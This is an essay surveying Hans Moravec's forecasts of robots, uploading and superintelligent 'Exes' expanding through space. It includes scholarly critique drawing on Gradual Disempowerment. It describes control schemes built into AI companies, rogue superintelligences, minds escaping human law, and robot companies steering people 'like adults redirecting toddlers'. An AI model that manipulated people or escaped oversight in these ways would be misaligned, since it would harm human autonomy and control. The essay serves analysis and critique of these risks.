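# Hans Moravec's vision of machine minds expanding through space and turning matter into thought

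## Hans Moravec and the texts that set out the vision

Hans Moravec is a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University known for his forecasts about the long-term future of intelligent machines. In essays and in the books *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1998), he described machines that surpass human intelligence, leave Earth and turn the matter of the universe into computers. He regarded these machines as humanity's offspring, "mind children" that would inherit its culture rather than its genes.

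Moravec's *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995) sets out the whole sequence. By about 2050 robots do all necessary work, and taxes on fully automated companies support the human race in permanent retirement. Human law keeps the most powerful minds off Earth, so companies move their dangerous research into the solar system, and people who want to become machines must emigrate. Moravec calls these emigrants "Exes", along with space divisions whose parent companies have failed. The Exes redesign themselves at will and compete, and those that fall behind lose their matter and useful ideas to their neighbours. An Ex surrounded by established neighbours can grow only by using its own matter better, so it rebuilds that matter into ever smaller and faster computing elements. In time this conversion overtakes the physical colonists at the frontier and spreads outward as a "bubble of Mind" at nearly the speed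 of light. Earth, at the centre of the bubble, is converted too, and its people continue only as simulations, if at all.

Moravec came to these ideas as a builder of robots. According to the profile that opens Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, from about 1993, Moravec was born in 1948, won first prize at the Montreal High School Science Fair with a light-seeking robotic turtle, and helped design planetary rovers for NASA while studying for his doctorate at Stanford in the 1970s. In the interview, he traced his interest in thinking machines to the science fiction he read from about age ten, especially an A. E. van Vogt novel in which a giant computer oversees contests that determine people's social rank. His laboratory at Carnegie Mellon worked on navigation. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989) describes a robot that uses sonar and two television cameras to map its surroundings,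 plan a route and determine its own location.

### The essay of 1978

Moravec wrote the earliest version of this vision at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) argued that machines would dominate the settlement of space because people need heavy equipment to survive there and machines do not. He noted that the Apollo project had put people on the Moon for forty billion dollars, while Viking had landed machines on Mars for one billion. He pictured solar-powered robot factories in the asteroids that would build more robots and factories. If they reproduced faster than they wore out, their number would grow exponentially, and once the machines surpassed human intelligence, their intellectual growth would accelerate too.

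Moravec expected "truly smart machines by 2010". He based the date on an analogy with evolution, reckoning that it took about 300 million years to get from the first neuron to the worm, about as long again to reach simple vertebrates, and about as long again to reach humans. Technology had reached electronic switching by 1920, electronic computers by 1950 and semi-intelligent machines by 1980, so he allowed one more step of thirty years. The result depends heavily on the choice of milestones, but he also supported it with a separate estimate of computing power. He took the brain to have 40 billion neurons, each able to change state a thousand times a second, and concluded that it was about a million times as powerful as the PDP-10, a common research computer of the time.

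The essay ends with a civilisation that combines all the life of the solar system and spreads outward from the sun, "converting non-life into mind". If it meets another expanding civilisation, the two might merge, and the process might eventually turn the entire universe into one thinking entity. Moravec reused this ending almost unchanged in *After Life* eleven years later. Expansion through space was therefore part of his vision from the beginning, but at that point he had not explained how competition would drive the conversion of matter or proposed laws to protect Earth.

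### Uploading

In the 1978 essay, Moravec also proposed that people could keep up with their machines by moving their minds out of their brains. This process is now usually called uploading, though Moravec's own names for it include transmigration, downloading and transplantation. He rejected genetic engineering because protein tolerates only a narrow range of temperatures and pressures and rules out many ways of building a body. He also rejected transplanting a brain into a robot body, because the brain's limited intelligence would come with it.

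In the *After Life* version, a robot surgeon operates on a conscious patient. The surgeon's hand, covered with microscopic instruments, scans the top layer of the brain and records the signals between its neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements to write a program that models the layer, runs it on a nearby computer, and adjusts it until its output almost perfectly matches that of the living tissue. The patient then presses a button that lets the program temporarily take over the layer's work. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the replaced tissue, and moves down to the next layer. At the end, the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the mind wakes in a machine body.

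The gradual procedure has no moment when one person seems to end and another to begin. But it persuades only those who already accept that a person is a pattern of information rather than a particular piece of tissue. The button cannot settle that point, because a program that exactly reproduced the old tissue's signals would lead the patient to report no difference, whether or not the patient's experience had changed.

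Moravec expected the transferred mind to change a great deal. It could think a thousand times faster, though it would have to turn down its capacity for boredom to make use of the extra time. It could also travel between planets as a laser signal and keep copies of itself as insurance against death. Minds could exchange memories and skills, and everyone would have a strong incentive to do so because other people's abilities would often be better than their own. In the long run, he wrote, a person would mostly remember other people's experiences. In his account, uploading saves people from being left behind, but they do not remain separate individuals for very long.

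### *Mind Children* and the power of the brain

Moravec's *Mind Children* (Harvard University Press, 1988) made these ideas part of a general account of evolution. Humans inherit both genes and a growing body of culture, which they store in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture still needs human bodies to maintain it. Moravec argued that culture can continue without people once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. He called the result a "postbiological" world, in which humanity's artificial progeny have usurped its place.

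The adapted article of 1989 gives the calculation behind his dates. Moravec started from the retina, the best understood large part of the human nervous system. About a million nerve fibres leave it, and each carries roughly ten results a second, such as the presence of an edge or a movement. A computer vision program needs at least 100 instructions per result, so the retina's work is equivalent to a billion instructions a second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose a multiplier of 10,000 as a compromise, which gave ten trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. Since the cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, he expected supercomputers to reach this level in a little over twenty years and personal computers in forty.

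Using either of the two ratios instead of the compromise would change the estimate by a factor of ten, or less than seven years at Moravec's rate of progress. Much more depends on whether software keeps pace with hardware. Moravec believed that it largely would. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI performance tends to improve as quickly as researchers gain access to faster machines.

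### Cyberspace

Moravec used the word "cyberspace" for a region of the physical universe, whereas most people use it for the world they reach through networked computers. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) explained how such a region would form. As robots spread through space, undeveloped frontier would make up a shrinking part of their territory, and success would depend more and more on refining the matter they already occupied. He compared this refinement to the miniaturisation that had turned mechanical calculators into modern computers. Eventually, every bit of matter in the inhabited region would take part in a useful computation or store useful data. In the interview with Blair, he compared the robots of the interior to white-collar workers and those at the edge to frontiersmen.

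Moravec wrote the essay for a talk to librarians. Asbahr (1992) posted the text, dated May 1992, to the discussion network Usenet as *Hans Moravec's Speech*, and the magazine *Extropy* printed it in March 1993. The essay added to the earlier picture an economy in which programs and uploaded humans trade their work for memory and processing time. The humans do badly because they must use some of these resources to simulate the bodies and surroundings that keep them sane. Moravec also suggested that later minds would replay human history many times, so the present moment is probably one of the replays. He did not yet discuss the fate of Earth.

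In this talk he described a more ordinary route to uploading than surgery. Ageing people would come to prefer remote-controlled and simulated bodies to their own, then connect their nerves directly to the electronics, and finally replace their failing brains piece by piece.

### Universal robots and Exes

Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (June 1993) presents the near-term part of his vision in its mature form. Its abstract repeats that of his *The Universal Robot* (1991) almost word for word. His forecast grew out of disappointing results in his own field. Early AI programs could prove theorems about as well as college freshmen, yet the best robot programs of the early 1970s took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec argued that evolution had been perfecting sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years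 old. He therefore expected progress to come from machines that first learn to perceive and move and only later to reason.

A "universal robot" is a mass-produced, general-purpose machine that runs different programs for different physical jobs, as a personal computer does for office work. Moravec predicted four generations of these robots. The table gives their computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

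| Generation | Period | Computing power | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS | Reptile | General perception, handling and movement |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS | Mammal | Learning from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 MIPS | Primate | Modelling the world |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 MIPS (1993 essay); 30,000,000 MIPS (1995 essay) | Human | Reasoning |

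A first-generation robot follows its program rigidly and has, in Moravec's phrase, "the personality of a washing machine". If it cannot finish a job in a cramped kitchen, its owner must change the kitchen or the software. A second-generation robot tries alternatives and gradually learns to favour those that work. A third-generation robot practises a task many times in an internal simulation before attempting it, and can learn by watching someone else. A fourth-generation robot also reasons about its simulation. If someone mentions that the bath is running, it can foresee the overflow and turn off the tap. It can also accept goals as general as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot". Given that last goal, the machines begin to design their own successors, which leads to the rest of Moravec's vision.

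Between 1993 and 1995, Moravec corrected his figure for the computing power of fourth-generation robots. His 1993 essay estimated that a human mind required ten trillion operations a second, or 10 million MIPS, but gave the "human-class" robot less than a third of that. The 1995 figure exceeds the requirement.

His predicted dates also moved later. His 1978 essay pointed to 2010, *After Life* put full intellectual ability at about 2030, and his essays of the 1990s put it between 2030 and 2040. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) expected machines to match human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050. Early commercial progress was modest. When Moravec reviewed the field in the early 2000s, the successful consumer robots he could name were Sony's AIBO pet and small vacuum cleaners such as the Roomba, neither of which was the general-purpose machine he had predicted for that decade.

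*The Age of Robots* also introduced the word "Ex", the laws that would send Exes away from Earth, and the competition that would follow among them. Moravec's essay appeared in April 1994 in the proceedings of the Extropy Institute's first conference on transhumanist thought. Its abstract mentions the conversion of the inhabited universe into cyberspace, but the essay itself stops before that point.

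### From *The Age of Mind* to *Robot*

Moravec had already drafted the missing part. In a note above the text that Asbahr posted in 1992, he announced a sequel to *Mind Children* called *The Age of Mind*, which Bantam would publish in about a year "if I work a little harder than thus far". Blair read the manuscript, gave early 1994 as the publication date and printed an excerpt. In the excerpt, the bubble of cyberspace absorbs old space probes, departing Exes and whole alien biospheres, all of which may live on as simulations without noticing the change.

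The 1995 essay, *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, evidently comes from the same manuscript. It refers to an estimate in "chapter two", though it has no chapters, and the same sentence appears in Blair's excerpt. To make the essay, Moravec shortened *The Age of Robots*, added the passages on the bubble of Mind, and ended with a revised *Pigs in Cyberspace*. It appears to be the first essay in which he states that Earth "can hardly escape the transformation".

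Two years later, Moravec (1997) reused much of this material in *The Senses Have no Future*, written for a congress on the senses in Germany. He repeated the account of the expansion nearly word for word, but replaced "Exes" with "robots" and left out the laws that protect Earth. The later essay therefore has conservative robots defending Earth from unpredictable robots, with no explanation of why the two groups differ. In the 1995 version, the difference is that the defenders are bound to human law and the Exes are not.

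By April 1997 the planned book had a new title, *Mind Age*, and a new publisher, Oxford University Press. Moravec hoped it would be published that September, according to a message that Leitl (1997) forwarded in *FYI*. Oxford published it in late 1998 as *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. Moravec (1998) kept the older titles for two of its last three chapters, which are "The Age of Robots" (chapter 5), "The Age of Mind" (chapter 6) and "Mind Fire" (chapter 7).

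The book covers time loops, which the essays of 1992 to 1997 do not discuss. Moravec's *Image supplement for ROBOT* (1998) lists diagrams in chapter 6 of these loops and of devices that would use them to solve hard problems, including chess. In his synopsis of the book, Moravec distinguishes "tame" superintelligences, which people could induce to support them for a while, from "wild" ones beyond human constraint. He says the future belongs to the wild ones. He also describes a "Mind Fire" that burns across the universe until physical law gives way to purposes and interpretations. Quotations on tame and wild intelligences and on the Mind Fire come from this synopsis, while those on the Exes, the bubble of Mind and the absorption of Earth come from the essays.

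## Laws that keep Earth for humans and send stronger minds into space

In Moravec's account, tame intelligences stay tame because human voters write the laws that shape their motives. He described this arrangement in *The Age of Robots* and kept its main parts in chapter 5 of *Robot*. He dated the strongest minds' move into space to 2100 and later.

### A pension from birth

Moravec began with the Industrial Revolution, when factories destroyed home workshops and left millions competing for too few jobs. Political change eventually halved working hours, so factories needed more workers and had to pay them better. In the interview with Blair, he credited the unions with the solution of shorter hours but said it "has run out of steam". Robots would displace so many people that the average working day would have to shrink almost to nothing to keep everyone employed.

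Moravec saw a flaw in the idea that most people might instead earn a living by amusing one another while robots produced food and goods. Entertainers today get part of their income from people who work in farming and manufacturing, and they spend it on the products of those industries. Once robots do that work, this income disappears, because robots do not pay for entertainment. In the extreme case, robots fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody can afford.

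Shareholders would escape this problem, because under present law a company's owners keep their claim on the profits even if it replaces its workers. They could go on paying for services, as feudal landowners once supported tradesmen. Moravec doubted that a majority with votes and free time would put up with a small class of idle heirs. He mentioned a proposal by James Albus, head of the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen shares in trusts that owned the automated industries.

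Moravec's own plan used the American social security system, which pays retired people out of the wages of current workers. As the number of workers fell, the government would top up the system with taxes on companies. It would then gradually lower the retirement age to birth. He wanted to keep the word "pension" because the plan would in effect retire the whole human race.

By the time he wrote *Robot*, Moravec no longer expected ownership to last. According to Dewdney's review of the book, *We, robots?* (1999), he predicted that capitalism would end within a century, because companies that paid their owners would lose out to companies that did not. In The Futurist's summary, *Robots* (1999), people own the robot companies "only nominally". Albus's trusts would fail for the same reason, since they too depend on dividends. A tax also takes money from companies, but a government can impose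 it on all the competitors under its authority, so none of them gains an advantage.

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) quotes a passage from *Robot* on what would happen without such a tax. Moravec compares humans with the marsupials of South America. Slightly more efficient mammals from the north eliminated almost all of them within a few thousand years after the isthmus of Panama joined the continents. In a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. Government coercion gives people some "breathing room", perhaps for a long while, but their survival then depends on the law because they have little left to sell.

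Competition between governments could weaken the law. Moravec expected large countries to lose importance and small communities he called tribes to set and distribute more of the taxes. A tribe that taxed too heavily would lose its companies and the income they provided. He also suggested that poor countries could attract robot industries with lower taxes, since the companies would no longer need a trained population. For this reason, he told Blair in the interview that he wanted international regulation, through something like the United Nations or the World Bank, to protect countries that could not protect themselves. Without a common minimum, communities would keep undercutting one another to attract companies that could settle anywhere. Moravec thought the tribes would learn to expect less, but he did not estimate how low the pension might fall.

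Moravec had few worries about how people would spend their retirement. In *The Age of Robots*, he argued that human nature suits idleness better than office work, because hunter-gatherers in a good climate worked for an afternoon and then had several days free. His main modern examples were Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where foreign workers paid with oil money did the work he expected robots to do. Citizens of these countries had free health care and education, undemanding government jobs or welfare, and some of the highest life expectancies in the world.

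### A vote for people and none for machines

Present law lets a corporation own property and make contracts but gives it no right to exist, so competition or a court can end it. Moravec expected future versions of the same rules to govern companies with no people in them. By the middle of the century, their largest expense would be tax, and most of their income would come from choosy human customers. People would control the companies by voting on taxes and laws and by deciding what to buy. But the customers' money would come mostly from taxes on the companies, so if voters lost control of taxation, they would soon have nothing to spend.

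Machines would have no vote. Moravec saw no precedent or motive for giving them one, and expected people to have few qualms about keeping even very superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage". He argued that enslaving a human takes force, indoctrination and constant vigilance because it works against inherited needs. A robot has only the needs its makers give it, so they can make one that enjoys serving. He found natural examples in the worker castes of social insects and in mothers who sacrifice themselves for their young.

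However, natural selection favours the help that insect workers and devoted mothers give their relatives because relatives share genes. A robot company would have no such tie to the people it served. Competition would favour the companies that won the most customers at the lowest cost, and devotion to voters would last only where the law preserved it.

The machines' contentment does not make the arrangement fair. A machine that enjoys its work does not suffer from it or plan a revolt, but its makers gave it that enjoyment for their own benefit. Moravec called such machines humanity's children, and few parents would defend raising a child to want only to serve them.

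### Law inside the machines

Voters' main job would be to protect their pensions. They could punish a company that broke the law, if necessary with force bought from other companies. But Moravec relied more on controlling what the companies wanted. In the corporate mind he pictured, powerful reasoning and simulation modules work out plans and predict the results. Much simpler conditioning modules then mark each result as desirable or undesirable, and so determine the company's character. Moravec would build the laws into these simpler modules. A company might be able to work out how to evade a tax, but it would dislike the result and choose another plan.

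Moravec modeled his laws on the three "Laws of Robotics" in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which require robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order. His version would be much longer and might contain the entire body of corporate law, with provisions on human rights and a system of weights to settle conflicts between rules. According to Joy, Moravec said in *Robot* that these laws should make the robot industries "nice".

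Companies of this kind would have no desire to cheat, and Moravec expected them to be "happy to die to ensure their legality". They might still interpret the rules creatively, so he allowed for a period of tuning in which people would correct the wording. Tuning works only if people notice a bad interpretation before it does serious harm, which becomes harder as the companies grow more intelligent than the people who check them. Moravec did not explain how voters would judge the conduct of a mind they could not understand.

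Moravec accepted that an accident, human malice or an unforeseen interaction between rules could produce a rogue company with superhuman intelligence. "Police" clauses would therefore make lawful companies act together against a rogue, by refusing to do business with it or attacking it. Antitrust clauses would limit collusion and force overgrown companies to split into competitors, so that no single rogue could overpower the rest.

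These clauses would need careful balancing, since they must require companies to combine against an outlaw but forbid them from combining for any other purpose. They also protect better against a fault in one company than against a fault in the law itself. If every company has the same mistaken rule, the companies that should police the others will make the same mistake.

Further clauses would limit the powers that companies may sell to people. Moravec feared people who obtained robotic technology for themselves. He worried little about ordinary human violence in a world where robots serve as sentries, detectives and bodyguards, and where robot physicians can rebuild a person from fragments or a digital recording.

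### The two ways to become an Ex

Moravec thought that a person who replaced body and brain with expandable machinery could become more dangerous than any company, because humans have no built-in laws. If governments banned the change, he expected some people to make it in secret, leading to "very ugly confrontations" when others found out. If governments allowed it freely, he thought transformed humans might damage the planet, by accident or on purpose.

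Moravec proposed an escape clause as a compromise. People on Earth may improve their health, appearance, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wants to go further must give up their legal standing as a human being, including the protection of the corporate police, the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, they receive enough money to set up a comfortable home in space. They are completely free there, and Earth neither helps them further nor interferes.

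Moravec added that voters might let people both stay and leave by copying themselves. The copy that stayed would be psychologically adjusted to prefer staying, and it would help pay for the other's departure. The adjustment resembles his method for making robots enjoy their work, except that it would remove the person's existing wish to leave.

Robot companies leave Earth for commercial reasons. They need enormous research projects to compete for human customers, but voters heavily tax large and dangerous facilities on Earth. In space, a small "seed" colony on an asteroid could grow to almost any size, like the robot factories in Moravec's 1978 essay. Earth's Moon might be off limits, at least to companies that would change its appearance. Once the colony is large enough, it can serve as a research division, sending product designs to its parent company and receiving market news in return.

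A successful company keeps its space division attached to Earth. If the parent fails, the division loses both its owner and its market, and it becomes an Ex. Moravec called the result "superintelligent wildlife" in an interview for *Wired* (Platt, *Superhumanism*, 1995). Unlike a former human, the orphaned division starts with built-in laws, but they rarely apply so far from people and taxes. It also redesigns itself without direction from human voters, so the laws matter less with each change.

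Moravec's system would therefore keep producing minds that no one on Earth controls. He wanted strong competition among companies, but competition causes bankruptcies, and each one may leave a research division behind. *The Age of Robots* contains no rule that would shut down such a division when its parent fails. Dewdney noted in his review of *Robot* that all of Moravec's regulations serve to move superintelligences into space, where they can compete freely. The laws protect Earth by letting the danger grow elsewhere. Moravec saw part of this problem and suggested that companies on Earth might expand their police clauses into a planetary defence.

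### Where Moravec expected trouble

The companies that stay on Earth would obey the law but be very good at influencing people. Common goods would be too cheap to bring in much profit, so each company would have to keep inventing things that customers wanted. To do so, Moravec wrote, it would build ever more accurate models of human psychology and use subtle cues to steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". He treated this as a normal part of the companies' work.

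These customers are also the voters who write the companies' laws. A company can influence them without breaking any rule, because persuasion is a legal way to sell things. Voters could try to prohibit manipulation, but they would have to tell it apart from good service, and the companies would understand human psychology better than they did. In the *Wired* interview with Platt, Moravec described a household robot that would explain to its owner "why something that you want to do isn't what you should do". He said it would do this because it loved its owner. The owner may be happy and well cared for, but the robot would have considerable influence over what the owner comes to want.

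Platt also asked whether robot companies might exploit loopholes, steal from one another or cheat on their taxes. Moravec answered that a malfunction could always produce a rogue, and described the police and antitrust clauses. Platt objected that Moravec was adding a second set of rules to deal with robots that had broken the first, and that the system still seemed fundamentally unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people designed the machines and the laws controlling them. He called this the most important thing humanity would ever do and expected it to occupy the best minds of the 21st century.

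Moravec was less confident about human control when Platt asked whether his work was manipulative. He replied that people like him were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", and that progress was inflicted on people in the same way as natural evolution. If people cannot change the direction of technology, it is unclear how they would hold a whole economy to the carefully written laws, especially when each company and community could gain by relaxing them.

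### Can votes and laws replace the need for human labour?

Moravec assumed that people could keep their votes, and use them to protect their income, after the economy stopped needing their work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this is unlikely. They describe a future in which humans gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden takeover or any plan by the machines to seize power.

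Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies serve human interests because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because societies cannot work without people. In the United States, wages make up about 60 per cent of the economy and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so most production is by and for people. If AI takes over the work, this dependence disappears. They argue that votes and consumer choices then lose much of their force too, because it came partly from society's need for human labour.

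Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that governments became more responsive to their citizens because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate people or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of rentier states, which live on outside income such as oil revenue. Where citizens pay little tax, they tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal.

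Moravec used oil states as an encouraging example, and the Gulf states do support his claim that people can enjoy life without demanding work. But people can live in comfort without having much power, and in Moravec's scheme retired humans need power too, because their votes protect their pensions. The Gulf states give little support to the idea that such people would keep control of the government that pays them.

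The pension could even weaken that control. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government gains economic leverage over its citizens when it pays everyone's income. They describe this as shifting a burden, because redistribution repairs the economy by making people more dependent on the state just when the state needs them less. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a similar scenario, in which AI displaces human labour and people can no longer afford basic needs. Its recommendations include managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. A pension like Moravec's would meet those needs, but it would not give people power over the government that paid it.

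Built-in law was Moravec's main protection against this kind of abuse. Today soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, and governments have to consider the possibility of revolt. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated security forces to weaken both restraints. Moravec's companies would rather cease to exist than break the law. But they would obey a bad law just as faithfully, so whoever gained control of the legislature would also command the companies.

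Humans could also lose control gradually, without a coup. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still make decisions in name but depend on AI systems to recommend, draft and explain laws. Voters who had to tune the motives of superintelligent companies would probably need similar help. This loss of control can continue even when every AI system follows its instructions correctly, so trustworthy companies would not be enough to prevent it.

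Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to culture. Ideas have always needed human hosts, and an idea that destroyed the communities that held it usually died out with them. AI systems that create and spread ideas would remove this limit, so ideas could spread even if they were ruinous for humans. In *Mind Children*, Moravec had welcomed the prospect of a culture that no longer needed people to maintain it.

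The two accounts are similar on the economy. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Absolute disempowerment could happen if AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, much as in the passage Joy quoted from *Robot*. Moravec relied on taxation to prevent this. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that taxation would last, because countries that keep humans in charge may fall behind those that do not.

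Nobody can test this argument directly, because no society has ever done without human labour. Even the oil states depend on foreign workers. Pensioners offer some evidence for Moravec's view, since they have stopped working and still use their votes to defend their income. But they live in countries that depend on the work of younger people, and Moravec's future has no such workers.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that such scenarios leave out human resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for treating technology as the main force in history. He argues that both include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, and that both show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to react to what they think AI will do, even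 before it happens, as customers can ruin a healthy bank by rushing to withdraw their money. They might form political movements and counter-movements, and resist perceived threats to their freedom. He calls an upheaval caused by the expectation of superintelligent machines a "social singularity".

This is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice the danger and organise against it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that AI surveillance could help states stop protests before they became effective. But Jedlička's point about anticipation matters for timing, because people who react early can strike, refuse orders or withhold taxes while the economy and the army still need them. Moravec's plan relies on a similar moment, when service workers outnumber the owners of automated companies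 and vote for a new system.

An early victory could put the pension and the inbuilt laws in place, but later generations would have to defend them without the bargaining power that won them, against companies that understood humans better than humans understood themselves. Jedlička claims only that resistance makes a wider range of futures plausible, including reversals and sudden breaks, not that it would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, limiting the influence that AI systems accumulate and strengthening human control over institutions, but they say that no one yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

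## Competition among the machines and former humans in space

Once Exes leave Earth, no police force restrains them or their neighbours. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec admitted that he could offer only "crude hints" of what would follow, but together they describe a working society.

### Life among the Exes

Moravec expected the differences between former humans and former research divisions to fade as both redesigned themselves and exchanged design tips. But individuals would grow more varied, because each would pursue its own plans in its own surroundings. Some would defend territory near the planets, close to the sun or among the comets, and others would leave for nearby stars. Some would die, through miscalculation or by choice.

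Moravec compared the community of Exes to pond water under a microscope, except that the creatures could be as large as planets and would often change shape by design. Large Exes would absorb small ones, and would sometimes divide or found new colonies. Parasites made of hardware or software would live off the rest, and many would begin as parts of larger beings. The Exes would barter inventions, discoveries, skills and even entire personalities over communication links that connected the whole community.

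Space would develop faster than Earth's heavily regulated economy, so an Ex would have to keep improving to hold its place. Moravec wrote that an Ex that fell behind would be "eaten", losing its matter and ideas to its neighbours. He thought this might happen routinely to people who stayed on Earth too long before becoming Exes. They would arrive with little more than a human intellect and enough money for a homestead, among Exes who had left earlier and spent the years since enlarging their minds.

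A latecomer could try to escape. In the *Robot* version of this passage, which Jim Fehlinger (2001) quoted in a mailing-list message titled *Re: Disquieting transhumanism*, some former humans spend their severance pay on fast starships and set off in an unexpected direction, hoping to be too small to be worth chasing. Moravec compared them to newly hatched turtles scrambling down a beach under hungry birds. Others negotiate the terms on which an established Ex will absorb them before they leave.

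Fehlinger found the idea of absorption at least as disquieting as starting work at a very nasty consulting company. In reply to his message, someone objected that the passage doesn't describe Exes waiting in orbit to destroy new arrivals, and that Moravec leaves room for agreements and contracts. That reading is fair, since Moravec's Exes need not be hostile to newcomers. But a newcomer has little to offer them and cannot go home, so a contract may only make its absorption more orderly.

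### Why Moravec expected little war

Moravec expected the machines and former humans to clash, and thought some clashes would destroy those involved. But he believed their superintelligent foresight would let them settle most conflicts through surrender, compromise, joint ventures or mergers. War uses up resources on both sides. If each side can predict the result, the weaker can hand over roughly what it would have lost, and both keep the resources they would have used in fighting. For this to work, they must agree on who would win and trust each other to keep the settlement.

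The trust would come from reputation. Moravec noted that a human can maintain personal relationships with about two hundred people. An Ex would have a memory more like a credit bureau's, with room for lasting records on billions of others. Trustworthy Exes would therefore find partners for exchanges and joint ventures much more easily than cheats. Immortality strengthens the incentive to be honest, because an Ex that can look forward to a thousand profitable exchanges has little reason to risk them for the profit on ten. A cheat profits once and then loses business with everyone who hears about it.

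Moravec's reasoning about reputation works best between Exes that expect to need each other again. A newcomer that has been absorbed can no longer refuse to deal with its absorber. Other Exes would have to punish the act on its behalf, and they would gain little from this, especially if they absorbed newcomers themselves. Human companies buy up failing rivals without losing their good name. Moravec seems to have accepted this limit, since in the same essay he praises reputation and expects the absorption of latecomers to be routine.

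Moravec took a harsher view in *The Senses Have no Future*, where he described the contest between crowded neighbours as "a battle of wits". A robot that understands matter better may take over a neighbour's space by force, threats or convincing promises about the benefits of merging. A robot that understands minds better may offer useful information, subtly slanted to make the recipient serve the giver's purposes. In almost every case, he wrote, the more powerful mind has the advantage. Merger was a way of keeping the peace in the 1993 essay, but by 1997 the promise of it was also a way to take a neighbour's space.

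Trade in ideas and personalities carries a risk that trade in materials does not. A buyer can weigh a shipment of metal, but it may have to run a program to find out what the program does, and by then the program may have changed the buyer's judgment. A seller's reputation protects buyers only if a victim can still tell that it was cheated.

### The constitution of an Ex

Reputation also requires something that stays the same. An Ex may replace its whole body, exchange parts of its mind and merge with a neighbour, so others need some reason to treat the result as the party that made an earlier promise. Moravec suggested that Exes would preserve their integrity by dividing their minds into a detailed design that changes all the time and a constitution of general principles that changes very rarely.

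He took his examples of this kind of continuity from engineering. Radio designers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors but kept the superheterodyne circuit, and bridge builders moved from stone to iron but kept the arch. Natural selection works by small steps, so an animal species could not suddenly adopt an iron skeleton, but an Ex could make such a leap. It would spread less by having offspring than by rebuilding itself.

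An Ex needs a constitution because even a superintelligence cannot see far ahead. It must deal with other minds more complex than its own, and its prototypes reveal only short-term problems. It therefore keeps principles that have worked in the past, even where it cannot calculate why. Moravec called the constitutions "deliberately unquestioned" and compared the arrangement to a country's laws and constitution, to a person's general knowledge and fundamental beliefs, and to the religious distinction between soul and spirit.

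Moravec expected former companies to keep much of their corporate law, and former humans to remain decent. "Why choose to become a psychopath?" he asked. He thought aggressiveness, fertility, generosity, contentment and wanderlust probably also had long-term effects that no simulation would fully reveal, but he did not predict which traits would prevail.

Now and then an Ex alters its constitution, by accident or after long study, or adopts part of another's. Exes with more effective constitutions slowly multiply and spread, while the least effective die out. Moravec concluded that constitutions would be both the DNA and the moral code of the postbiological world.

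These two roles can conflict. A moral code may require sacrifices, but a principle that works like DNA lasts only if it helps its holders survive and spread. Suppose that generosity slowed an Ex's growth by one percentage point a year and brought nothing in return. After a thousand years, the generous Ex would be about 22,000 times smaller than a selfish rival that had started at the same size. Moravec's case for decency assumes that generosity is repaid, which is probably true between regular trading partners. His argument doesn't support generosity to those who can never repay it.

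Moravec thought that an immortal might have to give up the freedom to choose what it becomes in order to survive. In his article "Harvard Doesn't Publish Science Fiction", he argued that in the long run "survival requires change in directions not of your own choosing", because competitors and predators keep raising the standard. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) singled out this passage in *Re: Moravec article available* as one he especially liked.

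### The cost of a simulated body

*Pigs in Cyberspace* describes uploaded humans facing the same competition in a region that has already become a computer. Moravec imagined a market there for memory and processing time. Some minds convert undeveloped matter into computing elements, and others solve engineering problems or write programs that customers can add to their own minds. Agents arrange deals, banks lend computing resources, and artists sell work at prices that depend on their buyers' tastes. A mind that earns less than it costs to run shrinks and disappears, or merges with another.

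An uploaded human competes in this market at a large disadvantage because it needs a simulated body to stay sane. Moravec's evidence was that people floating in a sensory deprivation tank begin to hallucinate after twelve hours. He estimated that a human mind would fit into 10¹⁵ bits, and that its simulated body and surroundings might take a thousand times as much. By these figures, the simulation would take up about 99.9 per cent of an uploaded person's memory. A thousand equally intelligent machines that needed no simulation could fit into the same space.

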